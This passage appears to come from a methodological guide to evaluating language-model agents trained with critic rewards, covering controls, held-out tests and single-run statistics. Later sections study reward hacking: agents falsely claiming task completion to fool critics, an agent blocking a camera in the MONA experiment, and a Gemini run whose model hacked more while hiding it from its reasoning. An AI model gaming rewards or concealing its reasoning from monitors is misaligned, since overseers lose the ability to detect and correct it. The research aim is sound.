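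An early checkpoint barely improved with either correct or random rewards. A much later one started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. Another checkpoint, from shortly after the model's developers switched to a more specialized mixture of training text, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards.

That average combines two very different outcomes. Four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four changed by an average of between −6 and +3.5 points. A single run of this control would have shown either a large gain or almost none. The checkpoint was also the most favorable of 12 from that stage of training. Across all 12, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

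Two further experiments show that gains depend on both the starting model and the prompt. In 16 paired runs, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. They also replaced the questions with random tokens, using 32 seeds per condition. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

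Mao and colleagues conclude that training can bring out an ability the model already has, even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Since the problems were new, memorized answers can't fully explain the gains. But the specialized training text may have included similar exercises, so familiarity with the type of problem remains a possible explanation. The researchers also acknowledge that the agents may only have learned a more reliable way to produce their answers.

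The highest scores from random rewards need particular caution because picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses the correct answers, even though the rewards carry no information about them. The average across runs is the fair measure of what random rewards achieve.

### A ladder of controls

No single baseline excludes every alternative, so a convincing paper compares the critic-trained agent with several.

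| Control | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Starting model with a good prompt, reliable answer parsing and enough output tokens | The original evaluation underestimated the starting model |
| Training with a reward for format alone | The agent only learned to present its answers properly |
| Training with random rewards | The training process helps whatever the critic decides |
| Imitating the critic's own answers or actions | The agent only needed better examples |
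| Using the critic to select among the untrained agent's attempts | The critic is useful, but training the agent adds nothing |
| Training with ground-truth rewards | The task or algorithm limits the gain, not the critic's errors |

Testing the starting model with a good prompt requires the fewest resources of any control and should come first, because every other comparison depends on it. A format-reward control needs only a simple program to assign rewards. The random-reward control needs as many runs as the main experiment. It should also reward attempts at the same rate as the critic accepts them, since the size of a GRPO update depends on how many attempts receive a reward. Shuffling the critic's verdicts among the attempts in each group would preserve that rate while removing information about which attempt was better.

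Selecting among several attempts can raise an untrained agent's success rate above that of a trained agent that makes only one. Suppose an untrained agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts, and a critic accepts 75% of successes and 28% of failures, as the simple OSWorld critic did. The agent makes four attempts at each task and submits one that the critic accepts, or any of them if the critic rejects all four. If all tasks are equally hard and the critic's errors are random, the success rate rises to about 60%. A trained agent that reaches 55% on its first attempt would do worse, although it would need only a quarter as many attempts.

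Comparing a critic's rewards with ground-truth rewards shows how much the critic could still improve. In the toy-moving experiment with RoboReward, the critic's rewards raised the success rate by 45 percentage points, while human rewards raised it by 70. The critic therefore achieved about 64% of the gain from human rewards, though that share is very uncertain because there were so few trials.

Even with the full set of controls, results can be misleading if the benchmark is contaminated. If training merely helps a model recall stored answers, the trained model could still outperform an untrained one with an excellent prompt. Researchers should therefore run the comparisons on problems created after the model was trained.

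### When bringing out an existing ability is enough

Someone who wants a working agent may not care whether training taught it a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. An agent that solves a task once in 20 attempts is of little use, and raising that to 16 in 20 is a real improvement even if the agent could already do every step of the solution. Higher scores that come from recalling benchmark answers don't help in the same way, because users bring new problems.

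If a better prompt alone matches the trained agent's success rate, nobody needs to train the agent. If training with random rewards matches it, training is worthwhile but collecting a critic's verdicts is not. To show that the critic's feedback improved the agent, a paper must report a higher success rate than both of these methods achieve.

### When a baseline is too strong

A baseline can also make a useful method look worse than it is. The fairest comparison gives both sides the same information, compute, tuning effort and number of attempts at each task. Comparisons with developers' instruct models often don't meet this standard, because those models have had further training with different data and budgets. A small research group may still have found a better training method even if its agent scores below an instruct model.

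Some baselines need resources that the new method was designed to do without. Ground-truth rewards require a reliable check of every attempt, which is often unavailable for the tasks where people use language-model critics. Imitation requires a critic that can perform the task, and a model that can judge a video of a robot may be unable to control the robot's arm. Selecting the best of four attempts works for a mathematics problem, but not for an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

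Baselines with extra resources, such as ground-truth rewards, are still useful as reference points if the paper states what those resources are. Scoring 10 points below an agent trained on ground truth may be an excellent result if ground truth won't be available in practice. The same agent would be hard to justify if it scored 10 points below its starting model with a better prompt, since anyone with access to the agent also has access to the prompt.

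## Tests in environments the agent was not trained on

Comparing an agent with a strong baseline shows that training improved it on the tested tasks, but not how different a task can be from the training tasks before the improvement disappears. To find out, researchers test the agent on tasks or environments kept out of training.

### Four degrees of being held out

A test can differ from training in its random starting conditions, its tasks, its wording or interface, or its whole world. For an agent that learned to shop on one website, the tests might look like this:

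| What is new | Example | Claim the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting conditions | The same purchases, with the products listed in another order | The agent does these tasks reliably |
| Tasks | Products that it never had to find in training | The agent can use this website |
| Wording or interface | Rephrased requests, or buttons with new names | The skill doesn't depend on the training format |
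| World | Household chores in a simulator | Training made the agent more capable in general |

Papers often use "generalization" for all four. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes comes from tasks similar to those in training, such as shopping on eBay after learning on Amazon.

A new random seed doesn't guarantee a new task. In *RLiD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to pick actions from a menu instead of writing them out. One of their test environments was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Of the 512 test seeds, 246 generated a puzzle identical to one in the training pool. For a version of Sokoban shown as images, the researchers built a new test of 1,024 boards with no exact duplicates of training boards. Agents from three training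 methods scored 4.7 to 7.9 points lower on it than on the usual benchmark. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the filter rejected 4,828 of 5,881 candidate boards and left a more unusual selection. Of the 1,024 boards in the new test, 728 were still rotated or mirrored copies of training boards.

Results on held-out tasks should be reported as the change from the starting model's score on the same test, because a low score may only mean that the tasks are harder. Agents that solved about 80% of small Sokoban puzzles with one box solved 29% of larger puzzles with two, but we can't tell from these two figures whether training helped or hurt on the larger ones.

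### Keeping a test set sealed

If researchers use a held-out set to choose a checkpoint, a learning rate, a prompt, or which version of a method to publish, the set is no longer held out, and the selection bias described earlier applies to it too.

Chen and colleagues logged test scores throughout development and acknowledge that this allowed them to adapt to the test. For one comparison they therefore wrote down a protocol before starting the runs. The task was Countdown, in which the agent combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The researchers chose each method's learning rate on 256 separate problems and reported only final checkpoints. They also set aside 2,048 problems that appeared in neither the training data nor the earlier test. These are the average success rates over eight runs per method, with rewards from an exact check of the result:

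| Method | Usual test | Untouched problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pick from the menu | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Write a rationale, then pick from the menu | 44.2% | 41.9% |
| Write only the answer | 32.0% | 30.3% |
| Write a rationale and the answer | 30.7% | 28.4% |

Every method scored about two points lower on the untouched problems than on the usual test. The usual test shared 32 of its 1,024 problems with the training data, and solving all 32 would add nearly two points to the menu agents' score. The two sets could also differ that much in difficulty by chance. But the menu agents led the agents that wrote only an answer by about 12 points on both sets, so the lead did not come from adapting to the usual test.

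Results on the held-out problems confirm the size of the lead for agents that chose answers from a menu, but not its cause. These agents had a correction for the model's tendency to prefer certain menu letters. Without it, they scored 33.1% and 31.6%, only about a point above the agents that wrote their answers.

### New tasks in a familiar world

Skills can carry over well to new tasks in the same environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with three and seven billion parameters in five text environments, using GRPO and rewards that the environments calculated. The environments were WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid).

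The researchers divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard, according to how well the untrained 7B model did on them. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, that model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4. The starting score may be slightly too low, because the model's failures determined which tasks counted as hard, but that can't explain a gain of 60 points.

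A much smaller share of the gain carried over in *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where agents trained on 80 tasks to improve machine-learning programs with tools that inspect data, code and training logs. The researchers then tested the agents on 25 familiar tasks and ten unfamiliar ones, which had new data sources or new quantities to predict. The paper calls the unfamiliar tasks "out-of-domain", but they came from the same five fields and used the same tools.

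The study compares two rewards. Outcome-only training used a test script, which gave a reward of 1 if the agent's program beat the original by a set margin. The new method, SPICE, added a score for each tool call. A frozen copy of the agent's own model calculated the probability of the call twice, once with a summary of a verified solution in view and once without:

score = average over the call's tokens of log(probability with the solution / probability without it)

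A language model supplied part of the reward, but only the test script determined whether the agent had succeeded. An agent therefore could not inflate its success rate by exploiting the language model's part of the reward.

| Success rate | Seed 42 | Seed 1337 | Seed 2026 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, outcome only | 48.0% | 46.8% | 48.8% | 47.9% |
| Familiar tasks, SPICE | 69.2% | 68.0% | 68.8% | 68.7% |
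| Unfamiliar tasks, outcome only | 44% | 42% | 43% | 43% |
| Unfamiliar tasks, SPICE | 48% | 47% | 49% | 48% |

SPICE led by 20.8 points on familiar tasks but only 5 on unfamiliar ones. The familiar tasks closely resembled the training tasks, and many used the same dataset with the same planted fault, such as a house-price program that fills in missing values with zeros. An agent could do well on these by learning particular repairs, without getting better at diagnosing new programs.

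The 95% interval for the 5-point lead, calculated over the three pairs of runs, is 2.5 to 7.5 points. It accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of tasks. Each agent made ten attempts at each of the ten unfamiliar tasks, so a 5-point lead is five extra successes in 100 attempts, and all five could come from one task.

Most of the paper's headline gain on unfamiliar tasks, a rise from 31% to 48%, came before reinforcement learning. Imitating a stronger model's demonstrations raised the success rate to 41%, and reinforcement learning with SPICE added the other 7 points. On familiar tasks, imitation added 8.8 points and SPICE 24.8, so the benefit of imitation carried over in full to unfamiliar tasks, but most of the benefit of SPICE did not.

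### New wording and new tools

An agent can also learn to depend on the exact format of its instructions. In an early study, *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) gave agents the same information in four formats. The first listed the goal, observations and possible actions on separate lines, the second changed their order, the third put them inside tags, and the fourth used prose. The researchers trained small models in two text environments, with rewards from the environment and five seeds per condition.

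Two of the models succeeded more than 90% of the time on household tasks in the prompt format they had trained with, compared with at most 45% before training. Their success rates dropped markedly in the other formats, which Aissi and colleagues called prompt overfitting. They reduced it by adding a training objective that made the model's internal representations of the same situation more similar across formats. They had to write a fifth format to test agents whose training had involved the other four.

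These models are tiny by current standards, but the test is useful and easy to run. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test by shuffling the menus on a second sealed set of Countdown problems. The menu agents scored 44.8% with shuffled menus and 44.5% with menus in the usual order. But they had seen shuffled menus in training, so the format was not new to them.

Yu and colleagues tested a larger change by replacing their diagnostic tools with ones from another developer. On five tasks, the agent trained with SPICE succeeded 48% of the time without diagnostic tools, 70% with the familiar ones and 66% with the new ones. For the outcome-only agent, the new tools raised success only from 44% to 46%. These results are better evidence that SPICE taught a general habit of checking before acting, though four of the five tasks came from the familiar set.

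### New worlds

Gains shrink further when the whole world changes. Xi and colleagues trained a separate agent in each of their five environments and tested it in all five. These are the changes in score for the 7B model:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
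| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the agents gained 41.5 points in the environment they were trained in and 3.4 in the others. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, which makes sense because both involve writing good search queries. But the 3.4-point average also includes a serious loss by the agent trained in BabyAI, which fell from 28.59 to 10.25 on WebShop. That drop outweighs its small net gain in the other three environments.

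Xi and colleagues think the BabyAI agent came to rely on the list of available actions it was given at every step. This explanation is less convincing for the 3B agent, because the same training raised its WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Each score averages eight attempts per task, not eight training runs. Still, the drop in the 7B model's WebShop score was probably not a fluke, because it appeared again when agents trained in another environment first. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, and further training in BabyAI lowered that to 23.0.

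Liu and colleagues report less encouraging results. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments and measured its success in the others, again with ground-truth rewards and three seeds. SciWorld, one of the four, simulates a science laboratory.

| Trained in | Gain there (points) | Average change in the other three | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
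|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

All 12 scores in other environments fell. The starting model may explain part of the contrast with the other study. Before reinforcement learning, this model had learned from examples in ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, so lower scores there partly reflect forgetting. But success in Sokoban, which those examples didn't cover, also fell, from 14.1% to between 9.0% and 12.0%. The two studies also used different model families, and no experiment has separated these causes.

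Liu and colleagues suggest that agents keep more of their other abilities if the training world has detailed observations and requires long plans. Realism seems to matter less, since training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle harmed other abilities less than training on the household simulator ALFWorld. With only four worlds, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well, and the researchers call this evidence indicative. The size of the gain in the training world doesn't fully explain the difference between agents. When the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for longer, until its gain reached 68 points, it still kept more of its other abilities than the ALFWorld agent.

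The researchers then tested one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant details to the observations in half of the training episodes. With this change, the agent trained on WebShop scored 25.8% in ALFWorld instead of 17.0%, and it also did better in Sokoban and SciWorld. The benefit was much smaller for agents trained in Sokoban or ALFWorld. The added details can also compromise a transfer test if they resemble the test environment. For example, the researchers describe putting a monitor showing a WebShop page into an ALFWorld room, but WebShop would then no longer be entirely new to the agent.

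### Success on one attempt and within several

A success rate usually counts one attempt per task. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@8. An agent with a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 83%. If, after training, it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@8 falls to 30%.

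In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with environment rewards. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. FrozenLake is a grid game in which the player can slip.

| | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@8 before | Pass@8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.3% | 25.6% | 47.3% | 34.0% |
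| FrozenLake | 17.2% | 22.1% | 49.2% | 30.7% |

If all the Sokoban puzzles were equally hard for the trained agent, a pass@1 of 25.6% would imply a pass@8 of about 91%. The measured pass@8 was only 34%, so the agent mostly solved the same puzzles on repeated attempts. Although pass@8 fell for this agent, it rose on Sokoban for two smaller models, and both measures improved in ALFWorld and WebShop.

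The paper calls Sokoban and FrozenLake "unseen" because their text descriptions are unfamiliar to the language model, but the agents did train in them, so the results don't measure transfer to new environments. They do show why a transfer test should report success both on a single attempt and over several attempts. A user who can check results and try again may be better off with the untrained agent, while a user who gets only one attempt should prefer the trained one.

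### The extra test for critic-trained agents

All of these agents trained on ground-truth rewards, except that SPICE added a likelihood score. The studies therefore show how far real skills transfer. An agent trained on a critic's verdicts may also have learned to exploit the critic, and those exploits can transfer too. For example, a convincing but false claim to have finished a task might earn reward in any environment that the same critic grades.

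In the earlier example of the simple OSWorld critic, a trick that spread during training raised the measured success rate by about 20 points without improving the agent. A paper that also used the training critic for its transfer test could report a similar gain in an environment where the agent had not improved.

A critic-trained agent needs a test in held-out environments, with success judged by a ground-truth check or blind human labels rather than by the training critic. Baumli and colleagues came close by measuring their agents' true reward on held-out tasks, but those tasks took place in the same simulated house or phone. Also recording the critic's outputs in the new environment would help show whether the agent had carried over a trick that the critic wrongly marks as success.

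Such a test needs many attempts if the real gain is small. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the average transfer was about 3.4 percentage points. To detect a rise of that size, from 40% to 43.4%, with 80% power, researchers would need roughly 3,300 attempts per agent, each on a different task. This figure doesn't include variation between training runs. Few teams can pay people to label that many attempts, so environments with programmed checks are more practical.

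### When a specialized agent is enough

Many useful agents never need to work outside their training environment. A company that wants an agent to process its own invoices doesn't need it to play Sokoban, and a failure to transfer doesn't invalidate the gain on invoices. The company still needs to test the agent on new invoices, ordinary changes in wording, and the kind of software update it will eventually face.

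Tests in environments the agent was not trained on are relevant if people will use the same model for other work, because training may have made it worse at that work. They are also necessary if a paper claims that training produced a generally better agent.

To test instead whether a training method works in many environments, researchers train a new agent in each one. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, the same method raised scores in all five training environments, by 15 to 65 points for the 7B model, although the resulting agents gained little elsewhere. An agent can also learn several environments in turn. After further training on TextCraft, the agent trained on WebShop scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the agent trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3.

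## What a single run can and cannot establish

Many results on agents trained with language-model feedback come from one training run per method, including the real-robot results for SOLE-R1. Gupta and Joshi warn that several central findings about faulty reward checkers rest on a single seed or a single pairing of agent and judge. A single run can provide anything from strong evidence to almost none, depending on the claim.

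### Claims and the evidence they need

A single run can show that something is possible. If an agent opens a drawer in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 14 of 20 afterwards, and a ground-truth check confirms the successes, then an agent can learn that task in that set-up. Failures in later runs wouldn't change this. But the run doesn't show that the language model's feedback caused the improvement, or that a second run would succeed.

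One failure can refute the claim that a method always works. Verma used ordinary GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, and training collapsed at step 10. GRPO is therefore not always stable on such models, but it may still be stable on many of them. Verma recommends a different algorithm as the safer default, though GRPO can work with a small enough learning rate and enough attempts per task.

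The failure also has to come from the method rather than from a software fault. When Verma switched to a newer Qwen model, training crashed immediately because the software handled some of the model's layers incorrectly, so the crash is not evidence against the training algorithm.

| Claim | What one run contributes |
|---|---|
| An agent can learn this task | A well-checked success establishes it |
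| This safeguard always prevents reward hacking | A failure refutes it, but a success barely supports it |
| This critic trains better agents on average | Weak support, unless the gap is far larger than the spread between runs |
| This method works reliably | Very weak support |
| Training with this critic doesn't lead to hacking | Very weak support |

### What clean runs rule out

If each run independently goes wrong with probability q, because the agent collapses or hacks its reward, the earlier collapse formula gives a probability of (1 − q)^n that n runs are all clean. The usual 5% standard rules out any value of q that makes this probability smaller than 0.05. The highest failure rate that remains is the solution of

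(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which is q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The limit of 31% given earlier for ten clean runs comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% at this end.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Someone who initially considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would, after n clean runs, expect the next run to fail with probability 1/(n + 2). That is one in three after one clean run and one in twelve after ten.

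More test episodes tighten the limit only for the agent tested. If it shows no hacking in 1,000 independent episodes, the same formula with n = 1,000 gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its hacking rate, but this is still only one clean run of the training method.

The limits also assume that researchers would notice every failure. If they detect only a share d of the runs that go wrong, the probability of seeing nothing in one run is 1 − qd, and the limit becomes

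q = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

With d = 50%, ten apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 52%. Three such runs don't rule out any failure rate, because the formula gives an upper bound above 100%.

A run can also look clean because it was too short. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Agents exploited some after 68 steps and others only after 478, and never exploited two. In two other studies in their survey, the training reward and the true reward drifted apart at about step 250 in one and step 450 in the other. Several of these problems would not have appeared in a run of 200 steps.

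### A safeguard tested on agents that had barely learned

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, found no reward hacking in a set of short runs, but the agents had learned so little that this result is hard to interpret. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can earn credit for rewards that arrive much later, so an agent can learn a harmless-looking first step that makes later cheating possible. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives each action credit only for the next few steps. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted about the task, an overseer who considers long-term consequences scores each action, and that approval is the reward.

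The test environment is a small grid in which the agent is meant to put a ball into a box while a camera watches. The agent can cheat by first blocking the camera with another box, which lets it score twice. In data released with the original MONA study, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

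Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two simple learned classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behavior, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the difference between the two was the approval. The classifiers are not language models, but as with a language-model critic, the question is whether the safeguard still works when the overseer makes mistakes.

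None of the runs with learned overseers returned to the heavy cheating seen with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the best run, the cheating rate was zero, but the agent completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the overseer may have been too weak to teach any coherent behavior, good or bad.

The training budgets make this explanation likely. Heath's runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The best run had 1,536 steps, which may amount to only 31 full episodes, since an episode can last 50 steps. Most configurations also had only one seed, whereas the original study averaged ten trials. Running several configurations once each doesn't replace repeating each one, because their failure rates could differ.

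A useful control would be ordinary reinforcement learning run for the same 1,536 steps, but Heath's main comparison takes its baseline figures from the original long runs. If unprotected agents also fail to discover the camera trick in that many steps, its absence in protected agents is not evidence that the safeguard works.

With unprotected runs as a control, even one clean run could be informative. If unprotected training led to hacking in 95% of runs, a useless safeguard would produce a clean run only 5% of the time. If it led to hacking in only half of runs, it would take five clean runs to make luck similarly unlikely (0.5^5 ≈ 3%).

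### An accidental penalty in a Gemini training run

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Google compared the model's behavior at the beginning and end of training:

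| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout training.

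The first run is enough to establish that a model can hack more while writing about it less. It also shows how poor monitoring can make a run appear to improve. Anyone who measured hacking by searching the reasoning for telltale words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

The evidence that the penalty caused the change is weaker but still fairly good. Comparing the start and end of one run can't separate the penalty's effect from other effects of training, so the second run is essential. Since there was only one run with the penalty and one without, chance could still explain part of the difference. But the penalty lowered the reward for reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, so a drop in such mentions is the change we would expect.

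The size of the effect is much less certain. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That 10% drop is far smaller than the 61% drop in hacking-related terms. Both figures can be correct if the model still acknowledged most hacks but used fewer words, or if the features that Google counted don't correspond exactly to hacks. Neither figure is a basis for predicting what the same mistake would do in a large production run.

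### Why researchers still run things once

Researchers rely on single runs mainly to save compute and labor. Ten runs of one method may use the compute that could have tested ten different methods, and on a real robot every extra run also takes hours of human work. Single runs are a sensible way to screen ideas, as long as researchers then retrain the best method with new seeds and base their claims on the new runs.

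Another argument is that independent runs may produce similar results. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) examined this with 18 models that research groups had trained on mathematics using different data and algorithms. Eight came from one starting model with 1.5 billion parameters and ten from another. Duan focused on problems the starting model solved occasionally, in no more than about 10% of attempts. Each trained model attempted each problem 64 times, and its gain on a problem was the rise in success rate over the starting model's.

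The runs agreed considerably on which problems improved. Duan split the independent runs into two halves, measured how well the halves' average gains agreed, and used this to calculate a "noise ceiling", the highest correlation with the average gains that any prediction made before training could be expected to reach. The ceiling was about 0.9 for both starting models.

That figure describes averages over five or eight runs, and single runs are much less consistent. Duan divided the variation in one run's gains across problems into three parts:

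| Source of variation | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by independent runs | 28% | 36% |
| Noise from the 64 attempts | 5% | 7% |
| Specific to the run | 67% | 57% |

If a share r of one run's variation is common to all runs, the common share in an average of n runs is

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

and the ceiling is the square root of R. With r = 0.36, the ceiling is 0.60 for one run, 0.79 for three and 0.90 for eight. A single run therefore gives a blurred picture of what training usually fixes.

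The gains from one run can still help predict those from another. One existing model's gains correlated with a new run's at 0.52 for the first starting model and 0.34 for the second. Measurements of the starting model alone, such as how often it already solved each problem, reached at most 0.36 and 0.17. Part of the agreement between runs was artificial, because all the gains were calculated by subtracting the same estimate of the starting success rate, and any error in that estimate made the runs look alike. With separate estimates, the correlations between runs were 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than those for the starting model's measurements.

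None of this shows that one run reliably estimates the average gain. Two runs can rank problems in the same order by gain even if one improves five times as much. The average gains of the ten Qwen runs ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points on the main set of problems. The results also don't carry over well to another starting model, since the two models' gains had a correlation of only 0.25.

Duan's runs differed in their training methods as well as their seeds, so runs that differ only in their seed would probably agree more closely. The study can't separate the two sources of variation. All the models learned mathematics with checkable answers, so it is unclear whether agents trained by a language-model critic would show the same pattern.

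### Measurements that don't need another seed

One run is enough to measure quantities that hardly depend on the seed, such as memory use and hours of training in most cases. A gain claimed for a training method depends more on the seed, so one run is not enough to establish it.

A researcher might try to avoid repeating the run by showing that the score was stable during training. Suppose the measured score of run i at checkpoint t is

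y = μ + b_i + e_it

where μ is the method's average, b_i is the lasting advantage or disadvantage of that run, and e_it is the fluctuation at that checkpoint. Comparing checkpoints within one run reveals the size of e, but b_i is the same at every checkpoint, so it cancels out of the comparison. A perfectly stable learning curve is compatible with any amount of variation between runs.

Averaging the checkpoints doesn't help either. Suppose b has a standard deviation of 5 points and e has one of 2. If we generously assume that the fluctuations are independent, the average of ten checkpoints appears to have a standard error of 2/√10, or about 0.6 points. The real standard error is √(5² + 2²/10), or about 5.0 points, which is eight times as large.

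The same mistake can occur with test questions, as in the Why2Speak experiment, where individual runs gave statistically significant results in opposite directions. Evidence that one seed is enough has to come from repeated runs of a similar experiment, not from the run in question.

Researchers with small budgets can at least show the evidence behind each number. Verma's runs used one or a few GPUs, and every number in the book has a label for the strength of its evidence and a path to the run's record.

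### Comparing one run with one run

A single run per method can support a claim about the methods' average success rates if the gap between the two runs is much larger than the known spread between runs of the same method. If the standard deviation among runs is s, the gap must be at least 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 times s to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Researchers rarely know s exactly. If they estimate it from k separate pilot runs, the required gap grows, because the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom replaces the normal one:

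| Pilot runs used to estimate s | Required gap, as a multiple of s | Gap if s = 2 points | Gap if s = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| s known exactly | 2.8 | 5.5 | 13.9 |

Few reported gains for a new critic are this large, but some effects in controlled experiments are. Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding the word "python" lowered accuracy by 85 points. That effect would pass this test even if three pilot runs had given an s of 13.

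The calculation fails if runs sometimes collapse. If a method collapses in half of its runs, as training with the exploitable judge did on MATH, exactly one of two runs will collapse half the time. Even at a collapse rate of 10%, this happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A large gap between two single runs may therefore mean only that one of them collapsed.

Repeated runs at a smaller scale can reveal such instability with less compute. If training a small model takes a twentieth of the compute of training a large one, ten small runs of each of two methods take as much as one large run. The researchers can then train one large model with each method to see whether the difference persists. The spread may change with model size, so the small runs can't supply an exact value of s for the large ones. But if a method collapses in three of ten small runs, one successful large run isn't enough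 to show that it is reliable.

### Predictions made before the run

Recording a prediction before training makes a single result more convincing, because the researchers can't choose the most favorable measure afterwards. If they examine 20 independent measures, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes a 5% significance test by luck (1 − 0.95^20). If they name one measure in advance, the chance is 5%.

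The prediction should also be specific enough to fail. "Training will change the agent's behavior" is nearly certain to come true. Lyu and colleagues predicted which trick an agent would exploit first and roughly when, so each run was a real test of their measure. But recording a prediction doesn't reduce the variation between runs, so a correct prediction of a 3-point gain is still weak evidence if s is 5.

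### Released checkpoints and logs

Releasing the checkpoints from a run lets other people test whether its results depend on the original evaluation. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which vigji (2026) used in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* to test a finding about another model. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, and OpenAI had developed a way to detect models that come to pursue whatever produces their reward instead of the intended task, and had studied how this tendency changed during reinforcement learning. The change they found didn't replicate in Olmo 3. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the change, but it doesn't refute the original finding about a different model.

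A study can also combine models released by many groups. In the study of shared gains, Duan trained only two of the 18 models, and the other 16 were public. Each group may have published just one run, but the combined models allowed a comparison that no group could have made alone.

Such a collection can mislead if groups release only their successes. Verma describes the field's published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. If a method succeeds in three runs out of ten and every group publishes only a successful run, the method will look reliable from the public checkpoints.

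Training logs help detect hacking that doesn't show in the final score. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an auditing agent with no knowledge of the judge flagged all six runs in which hacking had occurred. Under the clean-run formula, with missed runs counted as failures, six detections out of six are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%.

Logs of failed and abandoned runs are especially useful because they show how many attempts preceded the published one. A success on the first attempt and the only success in ten attempts can produce identical checkpoints, but the first-attempt success is stronger evidence that the method will work for someone else.
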